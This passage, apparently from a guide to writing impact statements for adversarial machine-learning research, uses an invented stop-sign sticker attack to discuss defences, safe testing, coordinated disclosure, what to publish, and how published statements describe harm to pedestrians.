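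With an ordinary classifier, this certified at most 4.8% of the test images, because much of a traffic sign's meaning is in a small symbol at its centre, and a mask big enough to cover a patch can cover the symbol too. Speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80, for example, look alike without their digits. When Saxena and colleagues trained the classifier on masked signs, the certified share rose to 60.0%.

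Accuracy on clean signs was 93.7% with the full defence, compared with 99.2% for a normally trained classifier without it. The defence also needs a lot of computation, since a camera that records 20 images a second would require between 720 and 13,320 classifications a second for every sign in view.

The guarantee covers one square patch over 2.4% of the image. If a standard American stop sign, 76 centimetres wide, filled the picture, that would be a sticker about 12 centimetres across. The proof doesn't cover a larger sticker, or several separate stickers like those Eykholt's team used. It also applies to a classifier that receives a picture of a sign, so it doesn't help if the detector misses the sign in the street scene. All the patches were digital.

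The team also reports 85.7% accuracy against actual adversarial patches, but this is weaker evidence than the 60.0% figure because they designed the patches against the undefended classifier. An author citing this work should use the 60.0%.

### Filters that look for the patch

Lyu and colleagues also mention "adversarial detection". Many defences of this kind search the camera image for a region that resembles an attack and blur or blank it out before the image reaches the detector. They are easy to add to an existing system, but they depend on assumptions about what an attack looks like.

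The broadest comparison is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine such filters on 11 detectors against patches that hide people. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 30.7 out of 100. The best filter, NutNet, raised it to 76.5 on average and 55.8 in its worst case.

A filter called PAD did almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 25 mph travels 335 metres. The filter that located patches best was not the one that best restored the detection of people, so a high patch-detection rate in an impact statement is weak evidence that a car would detect a pedestrian.

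These scores come from patches designed against the detectors without their filters. When Zheng and colleagues adapted the attack, it could substantially evade the existing defences, although filters with complex or random components resisted it better. Their physical tests used distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, all within the braking distance of a car at 25 mph, so they do not cover the distances at which a detection could still prevent a collision altogether.

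Simple filters can even help the attacker. When Lyu and colleagues compressed the camera images as JPEG files, BEVFormer-base's score for the camouflaged car fell further, from 0.191 to as low as 0.113. The score fell at every compression setting, although they write that severe compression can slightly weaken the attack. Heavy blurring weakened the attack a little, raising the score to 0.283, and hardly reduced detection of normally painted cars.

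### What current models withstand, and the cost on an ordinary day

RobustBench, the standard public robustness ranking for image classifiers, measures accuracy under a fixed set of strong digital attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 of the ranking's adversarially trained models in July 2026. The leading model for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, labels 78.8% of clean images correctly and 62.1% of attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, the best figures are 93.6% and 75.3%. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so these figures may reflect fading interest in the ranking as much as the limits of what is possible.

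Models below the best ones do noticeably worse. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one of the better classifiers in another group from RobustBench correctly classified 75.0% of 1,000 clean ImageNet pictures and 53.6% of attacked ones.

The ImageNet attacks can change each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness steps, which people can barely see. A sticker can change a few pixels by any amount, and robustness to one kind of change does not carry over well to the other. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that had been adversarially trained to resist faint changes of this size. In simulation, it scored 93.7 out of 100 for people in randomly patterned clothes and 6.0 for people in clothes with adversarial patterns.

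Training a detector directly on patches is harder. *IPG* (2025) points out that an object can be anywhere in the scene and the patch anywhere on the object, so making a new patch for every training step is impractical. *PBCAT* (2025) proposes adversarial training for detectors that face physical attacks. But an author should not cite a RobustBench score as evidence that sign detectors can learn to resist stickers.

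Robustness also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same design, and the robust models' accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 8.5 percentage points lower on average. Papers on defences rarely report this gap.

A small loss of accuracy can outweigh a large gain in robustness, because attacks are rare and cars pass far more clean signs than altered ones. At the invented crossing, a perfect defence would prevent 34 missed signs among the 1,200 vulnerable cars that pass in 30 days. If it also made those cars miss a clean stop sign on one extra approach in a thousand, it would cause 1.2 more missed signs at every similar junction with a clean sign. The gains and losses are about equal if one sign in 29 carries a sticker. If fewer do, the defence causes more missed signs than it prevents. A team that recommends retraining should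 therefore report how often the retrained detector misses pedestrians and clean signs, with separate figures for children, whom detectors already miss more often than adults.

### Measures that do not depend on the sticker

Parts that the sticker cannot influence, such as a stored map, can also protect a car. Redesigning the sticker does not change the map, so these measures avoid the problem of adaptive attacks on the detector, though they have their own limits.

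**Sensor fusion** combines the camera with radar or a laser scanner. It should help a great deal against BEVCA, which Lyu and colleagues tested only on camera systems, because a camouflaged Audi still reflects laser pulses like any other large object. It helps much less with a stop sign, since a laser scanner may detect a flat plate on a post but can't read the word on it. Heavy rain can also impair several sensors at once, so fusion doesn't guarantee detection. The extra hardware costs money, and the designer has to decide what the car does when sensors disagree. If any one sensor can trigger the brakes, the car will brake unnecessarily more often.

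**Map checks** make the car stop where its map records a stop sign, whether or not the camera detects one. If the map correctly records 95% of signs, the expected number of cars that run the altered sign falls from 34 to about 2. This is an average across signs, so all 34 cars would still run an unmapped sign and none would run a mapped one. A vandal who wants a film can try several signs until one works. Somebody also has to keep the map current, including for temporary signs at roadworks. The spatial memorization in some commercial cars is no substitute, because it only covers signs that the car has already detected.

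**Cautious behaviour** means that the car slows down for a crossing or a blind junction even if it detects no sign. Gilmer and colleagues meant this when they argued that designers must allow for missing signs anyway. At 15 mph, a car that brakes hard needs less than 4 metres to stop. Ignoring any delay before the brakes act, it would stop in time for a pedestrian detected 5 metres ahead, whereas at 25 mph it would hit them. Slowing to 15 mph for the last 40 metres adds a little over two seconds to the journey. The car still has to recognise the crossing, from its road markings or a map, and detect the person.

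For the sticker, slowing down is probably the most valuable of these measures, because it also protects people where a sign has blown over or was never there. But researchers can't build it into cars themselves. In an impact statement, they can recommend such measures to manufacturers and count them as mitigations for cars known to have them. If they don't know whether the cars at risk slow down, their estimate of harm should not assume that the cars do.

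### People who need to evade a system

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argues that the benefit of a more robust detector, which has been assumed so far, depends on who uses it and on whom. Security researchers call anyone who tries to fool a system an attacker, and that includes both masked bank robbers and masked protesters. A face-recognition system cannot distinguish between them, so a defence that stops the robbers also stops the protesters.

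Albert and colleagues describe how a state's surveillance of protesters could escalate. The state uses face recognition against a peaceful protest, and the protesters cover their faces. The state adopts published methods for recognising covered faces, so the protesters switch to adversarial clothing. The state then installs a publicly available toolkit that defends against such clothing, and eventually starts identifying people by the way they walk. At each stage it benefits from research published to make machine learning more secure. Albert and colleagues want researchers to ask how the systems they secure will be used, and want companies to refuse to harden systems for customers who would use them to violate human rights. They admit that voluntary rules of this kind have had limited success with spyware.

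Zhang and Evans (2021) made a similar distinction in the ethics statement of *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*. Their paper is mostly theoretical but could lead to more robust classifiers. They judged that greater robustness would be beneficial for most uses, including autonomous vehicles, but could be harmful for face recognition, where the ability to confuse a classifier may be useful.

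They did not explain why vehicles are different. The best reason is that a pedestrian on a crossing wants the car to detect them, while a protester may have good grounds for wanting a police camera to miss them. If the car fails to detect the pedestrian, it may within seconds injure them and others who never chose to hide.

This argument is strongest for signs. Hardly anyone has a legitimate interest in hiding a stop sign from cars, and a detector that resists stickers on signs is of little use for watching people.

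Robustness work is a less comfortable mitigation for attacks that hide people or vehicles, because surveillance cameras and driving systems can use the same kinds of detector. If researchers train a detector to find pedestrians in adversarial shirts, the police can use it to find people who wear Weckert's shirt to avoid police cameras. A defence against BEVCA might also help a licence-plate camera recognise a car that its owner has wrapped for privacy. The case for robustness still seems much stronger on the road, since a pattern that makes a car or a person undetectable in traffic puts lives at risk. But an author who offers such a defence as a mitigation should mention its use in surveillance as a possible harm, as Zhang and Evans did in two sentences.

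### How far Article 15 reaches

Authors could also argue that the law will force carmakers to adopt defences. The obvious law to cite in the European Union is Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. It explicitly covers adversarial examples and requires providers to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks.

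Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, however. Under Article 2 of the Act as adopted in 2024, only a few provisions apply to high-risk AI in products regulated by certain older laws, which include the EU's main regulations on the approval and safety of motor vehicles. Article 15 is not one of those provisions.

Articles 107 and 109 of the Act amend those two vehicle regulations so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it adopts certain further rules on AI safety components in vehicles. Article 15 can therefore shape future vehicle rules, but a carmaker does not break it when a detector misses a stop sign with a sticker on it. For now, the more relevant duty is the risk assessment under UN Regulation No. 155, if it covers stickers at all.

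The Act treats AI in the road network differently from AI in the car. It lists safety components for managing road traffic as high-risk, so Article 15 is meant to apply directly to, for example, a system that controls traffic lights from camera images. Even for these systems, the Act does not specify how many attacks they must withstand. An author who cites Article 15 as a mitigation for an attack on cars should write that it may influence later vehicle rules, and should not lower the harm estimate because of it.

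## Deciding what to test, disclose and release

The harm estimate for the crossing depends most on how often a car that has missed the sign also fails to detect the person in front of it. The sticker's developers could measure this, but a careless test might injure someone. They also have to decide how much of their work to publish and whom to tell first.

### Testing without endangering anyone

Researchers can use a simulator to measure how often an attack causes a crash, which nobody could responsibly do in traffic. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes an object designed to evade detection by both a camera and a laser scanner, and reports a collision rate of 100% in simulation. But the result depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces light, cameras and printed surfaces.

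*MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform for testing attacks at stages between pure simulation and track trials. It can test an attack on driving software alone, then on software running on a vehicle's hardware, and then with a physical vehicle connected to the simulation. In principle, a real car could then brake for a pedestrian who exists only in the simulator. Collision tests with real vehicles are also possible, but they need something harmless to hit, like the mannequins in Spivey and Watson's braking tests. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), on a lane-keeping system, reports a 100% collision rate from experiments with a simulator and a real vehicle.

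Papers that report tests on closed sites differ in how much detail they give about safeguards. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which concerns software that maps the road as the car drives, is among the most specific. The team had permission to use closed roads in an industrial park and gave three people safety duties. One operated the car, one watched for pedestrians and traffic while holding a remote emergency brake, and one handled the attack equipment. The equipment included a bright flashlight, so the third person also kept its beam out of pedestrians' eyes.

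In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) attacked the same kind of software with patterns that resemble shadows or wet patches on the road. For their physical test, they closed a private university road with university police approval, marked it off with cones and wore high-visibility vests. They drew the patterns in washable chalk and swept them away after each pass. A Tesla carried the camera, and the team ran the mapping model on the footage afterwards, so no automated car reacted to the chalk. Other teams should also run their models on recorded footage whenever they only need to know what a detector would output.

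Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, are less specific. Their attack projects a pattern onto a traffic sign in near-infrared light, which people cannot see but many car cameras can. They tested it in a basement and a parking lot, then drove past the sign, staying at or below 30 km/h for safety. In these drives, the attack succeeded in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames, depending on the speed and the attack's goal. They write that they took "meticulous precautions" to protect vehicles and pedestrians, but their ethics section does not list those precautions or discuss the risk to eyes from strong, invisible light.

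Wang and colleagues at UC Irvine kept other people and vehicles off the parking roof and made sure that nobody could see the altered signs from a public road, where a passing car might have reacted to one. If a closed site does not allow normal road speeds, a team can feed the detection rates it measures there into a simulator, as in the 2023 stop-sign simulations.

Public roads are suitable for filming unaltered scenes. Wang, Song and colleagues recorded about 20 minutes of ordinary driving and promised to blur faces and number plates in anything they released. But putting a sticker on a real stop sign would affect cars that the team does not control and people who never agreed to take part, and it would almost certainly be illegal.

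In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) criticised physical tests after reviewing seven papers on hats, clothing and eyewear that defeat person detectors or face recognition. Six reported tests on one to ten people, and the seventh gave no number. None discussed consent procedures or formal approval, and only one discussed harm to participants (from infrared light shone at the face). Many participants were the researchers themselves or their colleagues.

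The review excluded stop signs, so it applies to road tests only by analogy, though the analogy is close for attacks that hide pedestrians. Albert and colleagues want tests on people of varied height, body shape, skin colour and mobility, because someone may rely on the result in a dangerous situation. A test on one adult researcher is weak evidence about a child or a wheelchair user at a crossing. But testing more people on a road would expose more people to moving cars. A team can avoid this by filming consenting volunteers from a parked car and using mannequins whenever the car moves.

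They also point out that much machine-learning research is not reviewed by ethics boards because it has no obvious human subjects. A test with an altered sign could go unreviewed for the same reason. Pedestrians who walk past the sign are exposed to the experiment even if the board would not count them as participants.

For the sticker, the most useful test would put mannequins of adult and child height on a closed crossing, with the altered sign beside it. If a car detected the mannequin in each of 29 independent runs, the team could reject its worst assumption, a miss rate of one in ten, with 95% confidence. These runs would take a day or two, but the result would apply only to one car in one kind of light. Supporting the more optimistic figure of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a miss, which is too many for a track but feasible with recorded footage or a simulator.

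### Whom to tell

Coordinated disclosure means telling the makers of affected products about a flaw before telling the public. It is simplest when the flaw is in one company's product. When an attack targets an open-source detector, there is no single maker to notify, and researchers have handled this in different ways.

Zimmer and colleagues tested only open models and data, but they still informed Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi. They chose these car and camera manufacturers because the firms' systems resemble the one the attack assumes. They sent the firms their proposed defence along with the findings. The paper reports no replies, so readers can't tell whether any firm confirmed the problem or planned a fix.

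Wang, Song and colleagues also attacked an open-source model, but reasoned that "no single vendor owns a coordinated-disclosure clock". Their disclosure statement doesn't mention informing anyone, and they released the attack code. The premise is correct, but it is a poor reason to tell nobody, because open-source projects have maintainers and companies may build on their work. The researchers who tested in the industrial park informed the maintainers of the affected models and the relevant companies. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), a paper on cars that share sensor data, the team promises to work with the maintainers on defences before releasing any code.

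Evidence on how the car industry responds to vulnerability reports is only scattered. *RollBack* (2022), which describes an attack on car key fobs, says its researchers kept testing more cars because they expected carmakers to ask first which vehicles were vulnerable. The chipmaker NXP took the report seriously, and the vulnerability was confirmed at a meeting in March 2022. However, the weak component seemed to be the receiver in the car, and the key fob makers were probably not responsible for it. A report about a missed stop sign could face the same problem if the carmaker, the camera supplier and the software supplier are different companies.

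UC Irvine's team informed the maker of every car it tested and agreed with the companies to keep the models anonymous. For *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff* (2026), a study of flaws in a brake controller, the researchers proposed a collaboration to the controller's manufacturer before they began and contacted it again near the end. Two of the three affected carmakers received the results, and one carmaker supported the testing. The researchers also informed the American and Canadian road-safety regulators, a sensible step when a maker may not reply.

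### How long a fix takes

Repair times for software flaws offer a rough comparison. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites a study of six projects in which fixes took an average of 52 days after disclosure. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), which covers open-source programs that connect AI models to other tools, gives 37.3 days for the flaws that maintainers fixed. In that study, maintainers gave high priority to 33 of the 53 reports and did not respond to three.

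A fix helps only once people install it. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), which covers critical software flaws, found that faster disclosure does not necessarily lead to a faster fix, and identifies developing and deploying patches as the main bottleneck.

These papers give no comparable average for a car's recognition system, but the wait is probably longer because the maker has to retrain the detector, check that it has not become worse at finding pedestrians or clean signs, and install it in cars. Some fixes also need new parts. A filter on the camera would block the near-infrared attack, but Zimmer and colleagues note that it would impair the camera in low light. Their alternative, software that counts the shapes on a sign, cut the attack's success rate to about 2% in static tests but only to 25.3% in tests from a moving car.

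The brake-controller study shows that a fix can reach many vehicles, since the updated software was on about 310,000 units when the paper came out. But the researchers started from an existing safety recall, so the case does not show how quickly a carmaker would act on a researcher's report.

The speed of the rollout determines how much a delay in publication achieves. Suppose 1,200 vulnerable cars a month pass the invented sign, and that each month a share *r* of the cars still without the fix receive it. If a lasting sticker goes up on the day the fix is ready, the number of vulnerable cars that pass it will be

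1,200 × [1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …] = 1,200 ÷ *r*.

The total is about 1,300 if cars update themselves and *r* is 90%, but 12,000 if owners have to visit a workshop and *r* is 10%. If the vandal cannot make the sticker until the team publishes, waiting three months after the fix is ready would prevent 99.9% of these passages when cars update themselves, but only 27% when owners have to visit a workshop. A deadline designed for software may therefore give little protection when cars need a workshop visit.

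### What to publish

Publishing involves a separate decision about each output. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list outputs that range from basic results to code, trained models and easy-to-use tools. They argue that publication matters most to people skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. An expert can rebuild an attack from a paper, but a less skilled programmer needs the code, and a vandal needs a file to print.

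The paper is the easiest output to justify. Publishing it lets carmakers learn of the weakness and respond, and lets other researchers check the result. Publication also puts pressure on carmakers. *The Sound of Silence* cites an estimate that immediate disclosure brings software fixes forward by 35 days. But attackers can learn even from a paper without code that the method works and is worth pursuing.

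The case for releasing code is strongest when others need to repeat the experiment. A UC Irvine team tried three attacks on commercial cars. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them from the papers and consulted the original researchers. Two of the rebuilt attacks closely matched the published success rates, but the third succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% in the original paper. Without the original code, it is harder to tell whether an attack failed on a real car because the car resisted it or because the copy differed from the original.

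The same episode weakens the case for withholding code, because a competent team rebuilt all three attacks without it. AI coding tools make this easier, and Wang, Song and colleagues used one to help with their implementation. Withholding code still hinders people who would not make the effort to rebuild an attack, which may well include vandals.

Researchers differ in how much they release. Zimmer and colleagues released their code and a set of infrared sign images. The public repository for the survey *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) omits exploit code and any details that would make physical attacks easier to reproduce. The brake-controller researchers published a demonstration that confirms the flaw but does not reveal how to control the brakes, and they discussed only flaws that the recall had fixed.

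Of the materials a team could release, a printable pattern has the least public benefit relative to its risk. Carmakers can use it for testing, but the team can send it to them privately. If the team publishes it, a vandal only has to print it. Authors should also check their figures, since a sharp picture of a sticker can be printed too.

Naming the affected vehicles would let owners pay more attention at junctions and ask for a fix, but it would also tell a vandal which cars to target. As a compromise, UC Irvine's team listed five models and said it had tested four of them, so owners of those models still cannot know whether theirs is the one that missed the stop sign. It seems best to give the names to makers and regulators first, and to the public once an update is available. If a maker refuses to act, the case for naming the car publicly is stronger, because owners then have no other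 protection.

### Whether publication helps defenders more

Tramèr and colleagues defend open publication in the impact statement of their paper on breaking thirteen defences. They write that the computer security community, after decades of debate, largely settled on telling the affected parties first and the public after a reasonable time, so that everyone can learn from the flaw. They followed this practice and released their code. They accept that someone could use their methods against a deployed system, but they firmly believe that their work helps designers of defences significantly more than it helps attackers.

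This belief is reasonable. A defence that people wrongly trust is dangerous because a carmaker might install it and drop other precautions. Attackers also have no duty to publish what they find, so if researchers keep quiet too, defenders won't learn about weaknesses that attackers already know.

Wang, Song and colleagues argue that publishing their attack is more ethical than withholding it, because it worsens mistakes that the mapping model already makes on unaltered streets. They report that natural errors sent the planned path off the road in up to 28% of cases, against up to 52% under attack. But the 28% comes from scenes selected from about 6,000 as the model's worst failures, so it is not an ordinary failure rate. Attacks also differ from natural errors because an attacker can choose where the error happens.

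Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the case for publishing software flaws extends to AI research. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely and spreads automatically, and attackers might have found the flaw anyway. Where these conditions fail, publication may help attackers more than defenders.

Shevlane and Dafoe's closest example to a road attack concerns door locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, which nobody could do remotely for buildings around the world. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits social habits that are hard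 to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. That reason has little to do with stop signs, but their point about the difficulty of changing physical systems does apply.

Both sides accept that attackers may learn something from a publication, but they disagree about whether researchers may presume that defenders will gain more or must show it for each kind of work. Tramèr and colleagues' own paper would probably pass Shevlane and Dafoe's test, because they did not believe that any deployed system relied on the thirteen defences, and anyone who did rely on those defences could easily and immediately stop trusting them. An attack on cars already in traffic is a harder case, which depends largely on three facts.

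Withholding a paper to prevent misuse protects almost nobody if an attacker could do just as well by putting a bag over the road sign. Shevlane and Dafoe add that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than justify a release by arguing that another team would soon publish the same thing.

Publication helps defenders most when they can act on it. If retraining stops only the published sticker, a carmaker gains less than it would from an ordinary software patch, but it could still respond to the paper by adding map checks or slowing its cars at crossings.

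When and how much to publish depends partly on how quickly a fix reaches cars. If cars install it overnight, a short delay followed by full publication is justified. If it takes years to spread, a short delay achieves little, and it is better to publish the findings but withhold whatever makes the attack easy to copy.

### Decisions for the sticker

The sticker adds substantially to what the vandal with a camera can do, and retraining is only a partial fix, given the 55% result for a redesigned sticker. The team can't say how fast the rollout would be because it does not know which cars use the detector.

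The team therefore writes to the detector's maintainers, the carmakers and suppliers that might use it, and the road-safety regulator. It sends them the sticker design, the test footage and the results for the retrained detector, and asks each company whether its cars use the detector and how it would deliver an update. The team plans to publish after three months, but will wait longer if a company shows that it is already rolling out an update. It will not wait indefinitely for a company that doesn't reply, since any company could then block the paper by ignoring the letter.

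| Output | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paper with success rates and test methods | Publish after three months | Makers that the team overlooked need the warning |
| Code for measuring missed signs | Publish with the paper | It helps others test detectors and does not design stickers |
| Retrained detector | Publish with the paper, including the 55% result | It helps some cars, although attackers can study it too |
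| Code that designs stickers | Share with makers and with researchers who explain their need | It would help people who could not rebuild the attack |
| Printable sticker, including sharp photographs of it | Send only to makers and regulators | It would reduce a vandal's work to printing |
| Names of affected vehicles | Tell makers and regulators first, and the public when an update is ready | Owners can then act on the information |

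If code is shared only on request, someone has to do the work of judging requests, and a recipient may still pass the code on. Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, is a precedent for this approach. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, researchers could at first get its larger version only by emailing the team, which released it publicly some months later.

The companies' answers could change these decisions. If none of their cars uses the detector, the team could release the design code too, because its position would be close to that of Tramèr and colleagues. If one vehicle in ten uses it, instead of the assumed one in fifty, 6,000 vulnerable cars a month would pass the sign, and the team would have good reason to wait for the update.

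## Writing the statement: what published ones say and what they leave out

The sticker's developers must now fit their misuse scenario, range of harm estimates, partly successful defence and release plan into a short statement. Most authors would start by reading published statements. The largest collection dates from 2020, when NeurIPS required a broader-impact section in every accepted paper, and two groups of researchers have analysed it.

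### What authors wrote in 2020

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) studied what authors discussed in their statements. They sorted passages into themes, splitting or merging the themes as they went. One of the three read the statements in random order, and all three met regularly to check the grouping. They stopped after 300 statements, when further statements were adding little, and counted how many of the 300 contained each theme.

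| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| People or fields that the work would affect | 64.3% |
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Someone who should act to reduce harm | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
| When the effects might appear | 10.3% |
| Advice with nobody named to carry it out | 7.3% |

The 64.3% is less encouraging than it looks because the count was generous. It includes authors who named only a field, such as healthcare, and authors who wrote that their work would help other researchers. A mention of "autonomous driving" would qualify even if the author had never thought about pedestrians.

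About a fifth of the statements mentioned robustness, mostly as a technical merit or limitation of the work. Some authors connected it to safety, for example in self-driving cars.

Authors indicated who should act to reduce harm, such as companies, policymakers or other researchers, in only 24% of statements. In 7.3%, they gave advice but did not say who should follow it. If these groups do not overlap, fewer than a third of the statements contained any advice on reducing harm. Authors who discussed timing rarely did more than separate immediate effects from later ones.

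Ashurst and colleagues analysed all 1,898 statements, mainly by counting words. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138. They treated anything over 60 words as a genuine attempt, read the 361 shorter statements, and classed 185 (10% of the total) as opting out. They found 74 of the shorter statements ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The opt-out rate could range from 7% to 11%, depending on how the ambiguous statements are classed.

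Statements in the 96 computer-vision papers averaged 166 words, against 340 in the 35 papers on language. Two-thirds of that gap comes from one language paper, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and had a 4,337-word statement. Without it, the language average falls to 223 words, still about a third more than the vision average. Vision statements were close to the average length for the whole conference, but shorter on average than those in any other applied field with at least ten papers. Statements in health papers, for example, averaged 265 words.

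A statement's length is a weak guide to its quality, and so are the counts of positive and negative words that Ashurst and colleagues made. Still, one of their results fits what Nanayakkara and colleagues found by reading statements. Words similar to "negative" appeared in 80% of statements, but words similar to "limitation" appeared in only 37%. Authors seem to have been more willing to mention harm in general than to describe the limits of their own results.

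Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey in which nearly half of the researchers finished their statement within an hour, and the vast majority within two.

Neither study gives separate figures for attack papers or counts mentions of pedestrians. Both cover the first year of a new rule, when authors had few examples to follow, so later statements may be better.

### Attack papers on language

A more recent survey looked at security research specifically, though on text rather than images. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacking and defending language-processing systems. They looked first for an ethics section, then in other places where authors might discuss ethics, and finally searched the whole text for related words. They found no discussion of ethics in 51% of the papers, and only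 37% mentioned possible misuse.

Papers on backdoor attacks were the most likely to mention misuse, and papers on adversarial attacks were the least likely. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training so that a hidden trigger makes it misbehave. Some papers stated that their work carried no risk, and this was more common in papers on defences.

The survey's 80 papers come from language conferences, so they can't be used to estimate how often vision authors discuss misuse. Those conferences have their own rules and customs, and the typical harms are different. An attack on a language system might expose private data or help someone spread hate speech, while an attack on a car's detector could injure someone. Vision authors might mention misuse more often because a road accident is their stock example. But they might also share the language authors' habit of treating adversarial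 examples as an ordinary technical problem.

Whether researchers tell manufacturers about a flaw may depend on their research community. Lent and colleagues found no paper among the 80 they surveyed whose authors clearly reported doing so before publication. Yet the teams behind the near-infrared attack and the UC Irvine car tests both informed manufacturers. Both teams work on vehicle security, and security researchers have long expected this of one another. A vision researcher who has never worked with them may not know about the custom.

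### Four statements from attack and robustness papers

Individual statements show more clearly what authors leave out. Two robustness papers provide useful examples. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a new way to measure robustness, and *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) proposed a defence.

Two more statements come from attack papers. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes a black-box attack that needs only the label a classifier returns, not its confidence scores. *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses an image generator to make new pictures of an object, such as a particular dog, that people recognise but a classifier mislabels.

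| Authors | People they name | How harm would happen | Likelihood | Mitigation they offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giraudon and colleagues | None | A car takes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign | None | A measure of robustness, not a defence |
| Lindqvist | "the people that use" the systems | Not explained | None | A new defence, tested on small digital images |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | None, apart from the public in general | Wrong labels create unspecified "security risks" | "no potential negative impact" | Others can use the attack to find and fix weaknesses |
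| Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues | None | Someone evades or manipulates a classifier | None | Release for research only, and a list of existing kinds of defence |

These are examples, not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common any fault is. None of the four statements mentions pedestrians, cyclists or anyone else outside a car, and neither does the BEVCA team's statement about its camouflaged Audi. The near-infrared paper's ethics section mentions pedestrians, but only in connection with the team's own tests.

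### Danger that only motivates the work

Giraudon and colleagues explain most clearly how someone could get hurt. They write that adversarial attacks "can prove to be life-threatening" and cite the stop-sign stickers made by Eykholt's team. They say that a classifier reads the altered sign as a speed limit, and that a self-driving car could "of course" behave very dangerously as a result.

The words "of course" stand in for an account of how the classifier's label would affect the car's braking. Giraudon and colleagues couldn't have cited the simulations in which published stickers failed to make a car cross the stop line, because those came three years later, but they could have written that the sticker experiment measured only component-level success.

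The danger also has little to do with their measure, which starts from the smallest change to an image that alters its label and allows for some images being harder to classify than others. This makes it easier to compare two classifiers fairly. When they split 100 test images into an easy half and a hard half, the usual average differed about four times as much between the halves as their measure did.

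But they tested it on handwritten digits and tiny pictures, not on traffic signs. They also estimated the smallest harmful change by trying up to 5,000 random ones at each step. An attacker would choose the change deliberately and could probably find a smaller one, so a classifier with a good score could still be vulnerable to a sticker. It would have been more accurate to write that the measure may help developers choose between classifiers, which is a modest but real benefit.

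Unlike most others who write these statements, they note that rain and fog can also mislead classifiers, and a pedestrian is far more likely to meet a car in the rain than one approaching an adversarial sticker.

In a three-sentence statement, Lindqvist argues that robust classifiers are crucial because developers are putting classifiers into safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, and attacks on the classifiers would affect these systems and "the people that use them". That phrase covers a car's passengers but leaves out pedestrians, who do not use the car and are much more likely to be badly hurt.

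The statement presents robustness as the answer, and the paper offers a defence, so a reader may assume that the defence would help in the self-driving car. The defence adds a decoy class for every real class and trains the classifier on each picture twice, once with the real label and once with the decoy label. An attack that searches for the nearest wrong answer then tends to end at the decoy, which the program converts back to the right label. On CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures, the defended classifier was right 86.2% of the time under one standard attack, compared with 8.9% for the undefended one.

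However, Lindqvist writes that the defence could fail against targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and excludes them from the threat model. The paper's introduction shows why defences matter with the example of a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. That example came from a targeted attack, so Lindqvist does not claim that the defence would stop it.

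It also did much worse against some attacks prepared on an undefended classifier. Two kinds of attack that allow larger changes cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 35% and 37%. A carmaker could have learned about both limits from one more sentence in the statement.

### "Research purposes only"

Wang, Zuo and colleagues discuss harm twice and reach different conclusions. At the end of their experiments section, they write that their methods are only for studying adversarial machine learning and robustness, target no real system, and have "no potential negative impact." In an appendix on societal impact, they write that attacks like theirs could create security risks in real applications. They add that testing with such attacks can prevent failures with "dire consequences", and give autonomous vehicles as an example.

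The purpose of research does not limit how other people use it. The code for this attack is public, so anyone can run it for any reason. The main text tells readers that there is no risk, and only those who read the appendix will learn that there is one.

A more specific statement could have been both more accurate and more reassuring. The attack changes the pixels of an image file, each by up to 5% of the brightness range. The better of its two versions needed an average of 198 to 686 queries per image, depending on the classifier. To use it on a car, someone would have to send hundreds of trial images to the car's classifier and then alter the camera's output, neither of which a vandal on the pavement can do.

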